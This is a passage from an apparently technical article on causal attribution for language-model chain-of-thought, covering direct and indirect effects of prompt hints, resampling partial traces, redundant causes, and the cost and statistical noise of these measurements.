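The total effect of the hint is 0.80. Adding it to the prompt without changing the reasoning gives a direct effect of 0.20, and changing only the reasoning gives an indirect effect of 0.40. These add up to 0.60. The other 0.20 appears only when both change, perhaps because the model relies more on the biased reasoning when the hint supports it.

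*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) instead defines the mediated effect as the total effect minus the direct effect, which would be 0.60 in this example. Anyone comparing path scores with an indirect effect therefore has to say which definition they are using. Under the subtraction definition, the direct and mediated effects always add up to the total, so checking that they do doesn't show that the estimates are right. An earlier version of the paper reported such a check, and the current version removed it for this reason.

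Zaman and Srivastava used the 0.40 kind of indirect effect in their study of hints. The model always chose the most probable token, so each version of a prompt produced only one trace. The hint pointed to an option other than the model's original answer. The study focused on questions where the model switched to the hinted option, so the results don't measure the hint's average effect. The professor hint made Gemma 3 4B switch on 1,427 of 2,376 ARC-Easy questions, but Llama 3.2 3B switched on only 161.

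Zaman and Srivastava chart the effect sizes without giving numbers. With the professor hint, the direct effect was clearly larger than the indirect effect for Gemma on two of the three datasets, while the indirect effect was larger for Llama 3 8B on two. The Llama result may depend on few examples, because much of that model's hinted reasoning was empty or degenerate. A related test on the same two datasets could use only 16 of 150 traces on one and 24 of 175 on the other. For the larger Qwen 3 32B, a hint in metadata had a negative indirect effect, meaning the reasoning partly counteracted the hint.

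Reasoning may carry a hint's influence without mentioning the hint, but a complete trace often states its conclusion. A model that reads "so the answer is B" may just copy B, and we would then learn little from the experiment about the effect of the earlier steps.

### Moving part of a trace to another prompt

Macar and colleagues dealt with this by moving only the beginning of a trace. They used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and 40 multiple-choice questions on which a professor's hint made the model choose the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more often. For each question, they chose one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut the trace off after each sentence, placed each partial trace after the prompt without the hint, and generated 100 completions from each.

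The hinted answer usually became more common gradually, with no jump at a single sentence. If the hint worked through many small changes, adding up all the paths would describe its influence better than tracing the strongest one. But the researchers had chosen traces that ended in the hinted answer, so its share had to rise at some point, whatever the cause. Unhinted traces that reached the same answer would be a fairer comparison. Other evidence suggests that the hint changed the reasoning, since the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30% less often with the hint.

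In another experiment, they changed only the name on the résumé in the prompt and generated 500 traces from Qwen3-8B for each version. They grouped similar sentences and used regression to estimate how much of the difference in interview decisions between Black female and White male names passed through the reasoning. The estimate averaged 77.5% across eight résumés. They didn't intervene on any sentence in this analysis, so some sentences may have accompanied a decision without causing it.

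### When either of two sentences is enough

Suppose a prompt says that a café closes every Tuesday and that it is closed for repairs throughout March. Asked whether it will be open on a Tuesday in March, the model writes one sentence about Tuesdays and one about the repairs, then answers "no". Either fact is enough. The invented probabilities below come from removing facts from the prompt and regenerating the reasoning:

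| Facts left in the prompt | Probability of "no" |
|---|---|
| both | 0.98 |
| Tuesdays only | 0.98 |
| repairs only | 0.98 |
| neither | 0.10 |

Removing either fact alone doesn't change the answer, so a test that removes one item at a time gives both facts a score of zero. Replacing just one of the reasoning sentences would also leave the answer unchanged, because the other sentence still supports it.

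Now suppose the answer takes 0.50 of its direct influence from the Tuesday sentence, 0.40 from the repairs sentence and 0.10 from the question. Each of these sentences takes 0.90 from its own fact and 0.10 from the question. The path sum is 0.45 for the Tuesday fact, 0.36 for the repairs fact and 0.19 for the question. The strongest path runs from the Tuesday fact through its sentence to the answer, so it leaves out the repairs fact.

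The path sum gives a better account of what supported the answer, but its scores don't show that either fact alone was enough, because they could be the same if both had been necessary. Removing the facts separately and then together distinguishes these cases. If both were necessary, removing either one would lower the answer's probability.

The formula that Yuan and colleagues use to balance images against text can combine such results into scores by averaging each item's effect over both orders of removal. In this example, removing either fact first changes nothing and removing it second lowers the probability by 0.88, so each fact scores 0.44.

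Finding the right pair of units to remove is harder in a long trace. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, which introduced AttriCoT, tested a version that also removes random pairs from a frozen trace. On grade-school mathematics problems, its score improved by less than 1%. A trace with 100 units has 4,950 pairs, and this version would try only about 100 of them, so it would probably miss two particular sentences that could replace each other.

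### Cost and noise

Resampling every sentence of an average trace in the Thought Anchors experiment takes about 14,400 continuations. If each is about half as long as the full trace, the model generates 30 million tokens. Testing only ten prompt items, with 100 full traces for each and 100 for the original prompt, takes about 4.6 million tokens and is enough for someone who only wants to check prompt attributions.

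Even 100 runs leave considerable noise. If an answer has a probability near one half, the difference between two groups of 100 has a standard error of about 0.07, so differences below about 0.14 could be chance. Counting only replacement sentences with a different meaning increases the noise. If just 10 of the 100 replacements qualify, differences below about 0.33 could be chance.

Matching regenerated text with the original causes further errors. Sentences that differ only in a number may have similar embeddings, so "7 × 12 = 84" and "7 × 12 = 82" might count as the same sentence. The test would then discard the replacement most likely to change the answer. For arithmetic, comparing the numbers as well would be safer.

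### Comparing path scores with regenerated traces

No study seems to have compared path sums or strongest paths with the effects of resampling the reasoning. In the closest comparison, Bogdan and colleagues measured direct influence by blocking attention to each sentence and recording how the model's predictions changed in every later sentence. These scores had an average correlation of 0.20 with the resampling scores, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected, because resampling also measures indirect influence. Summing paths through the same direct scores would show whether including indirect influence raises the correlation.

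*Bridge Evidence* (2026) gives a reason not to assume that it would. The study deleted one of the ten documents shown to a search agent at one step of a multi-step search, then let the agent continue from there. A measure of a document's usefulness taken without this replay didn't predict how much the document mattered to the search. A path score computed from a fixed trace could fail for the same reason, although it is a different measure.

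A direct test would use prompts on which the two methods disagree. In the earlier example with five paths from each prompt token, the path sum ranks $a$ first and the strongest path ranks $b$ first. Changing each token separately and regenerating the reasoning would show which token has the larger effect on the answer. Over many of these prompts, the better method would more often rank the token with the larger effect first. Both methods should use the same edge weights, because a difference in weights could otherwise determine the result.

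The edge weights also have to measure the kind of influence that regeneration changes. CAGE's edges can represent changes in wording, so its scores can fairly be compared with the full effect of regeneration. VTRACE's edges follow internal states over a fixed text, so low agreement with regeneration might only mean that most of the influence passed through the words. Path scores also describe one trace, while regeneration averages over many, so averaging path scores over several traces of the same prompt would make the comparison fairer.
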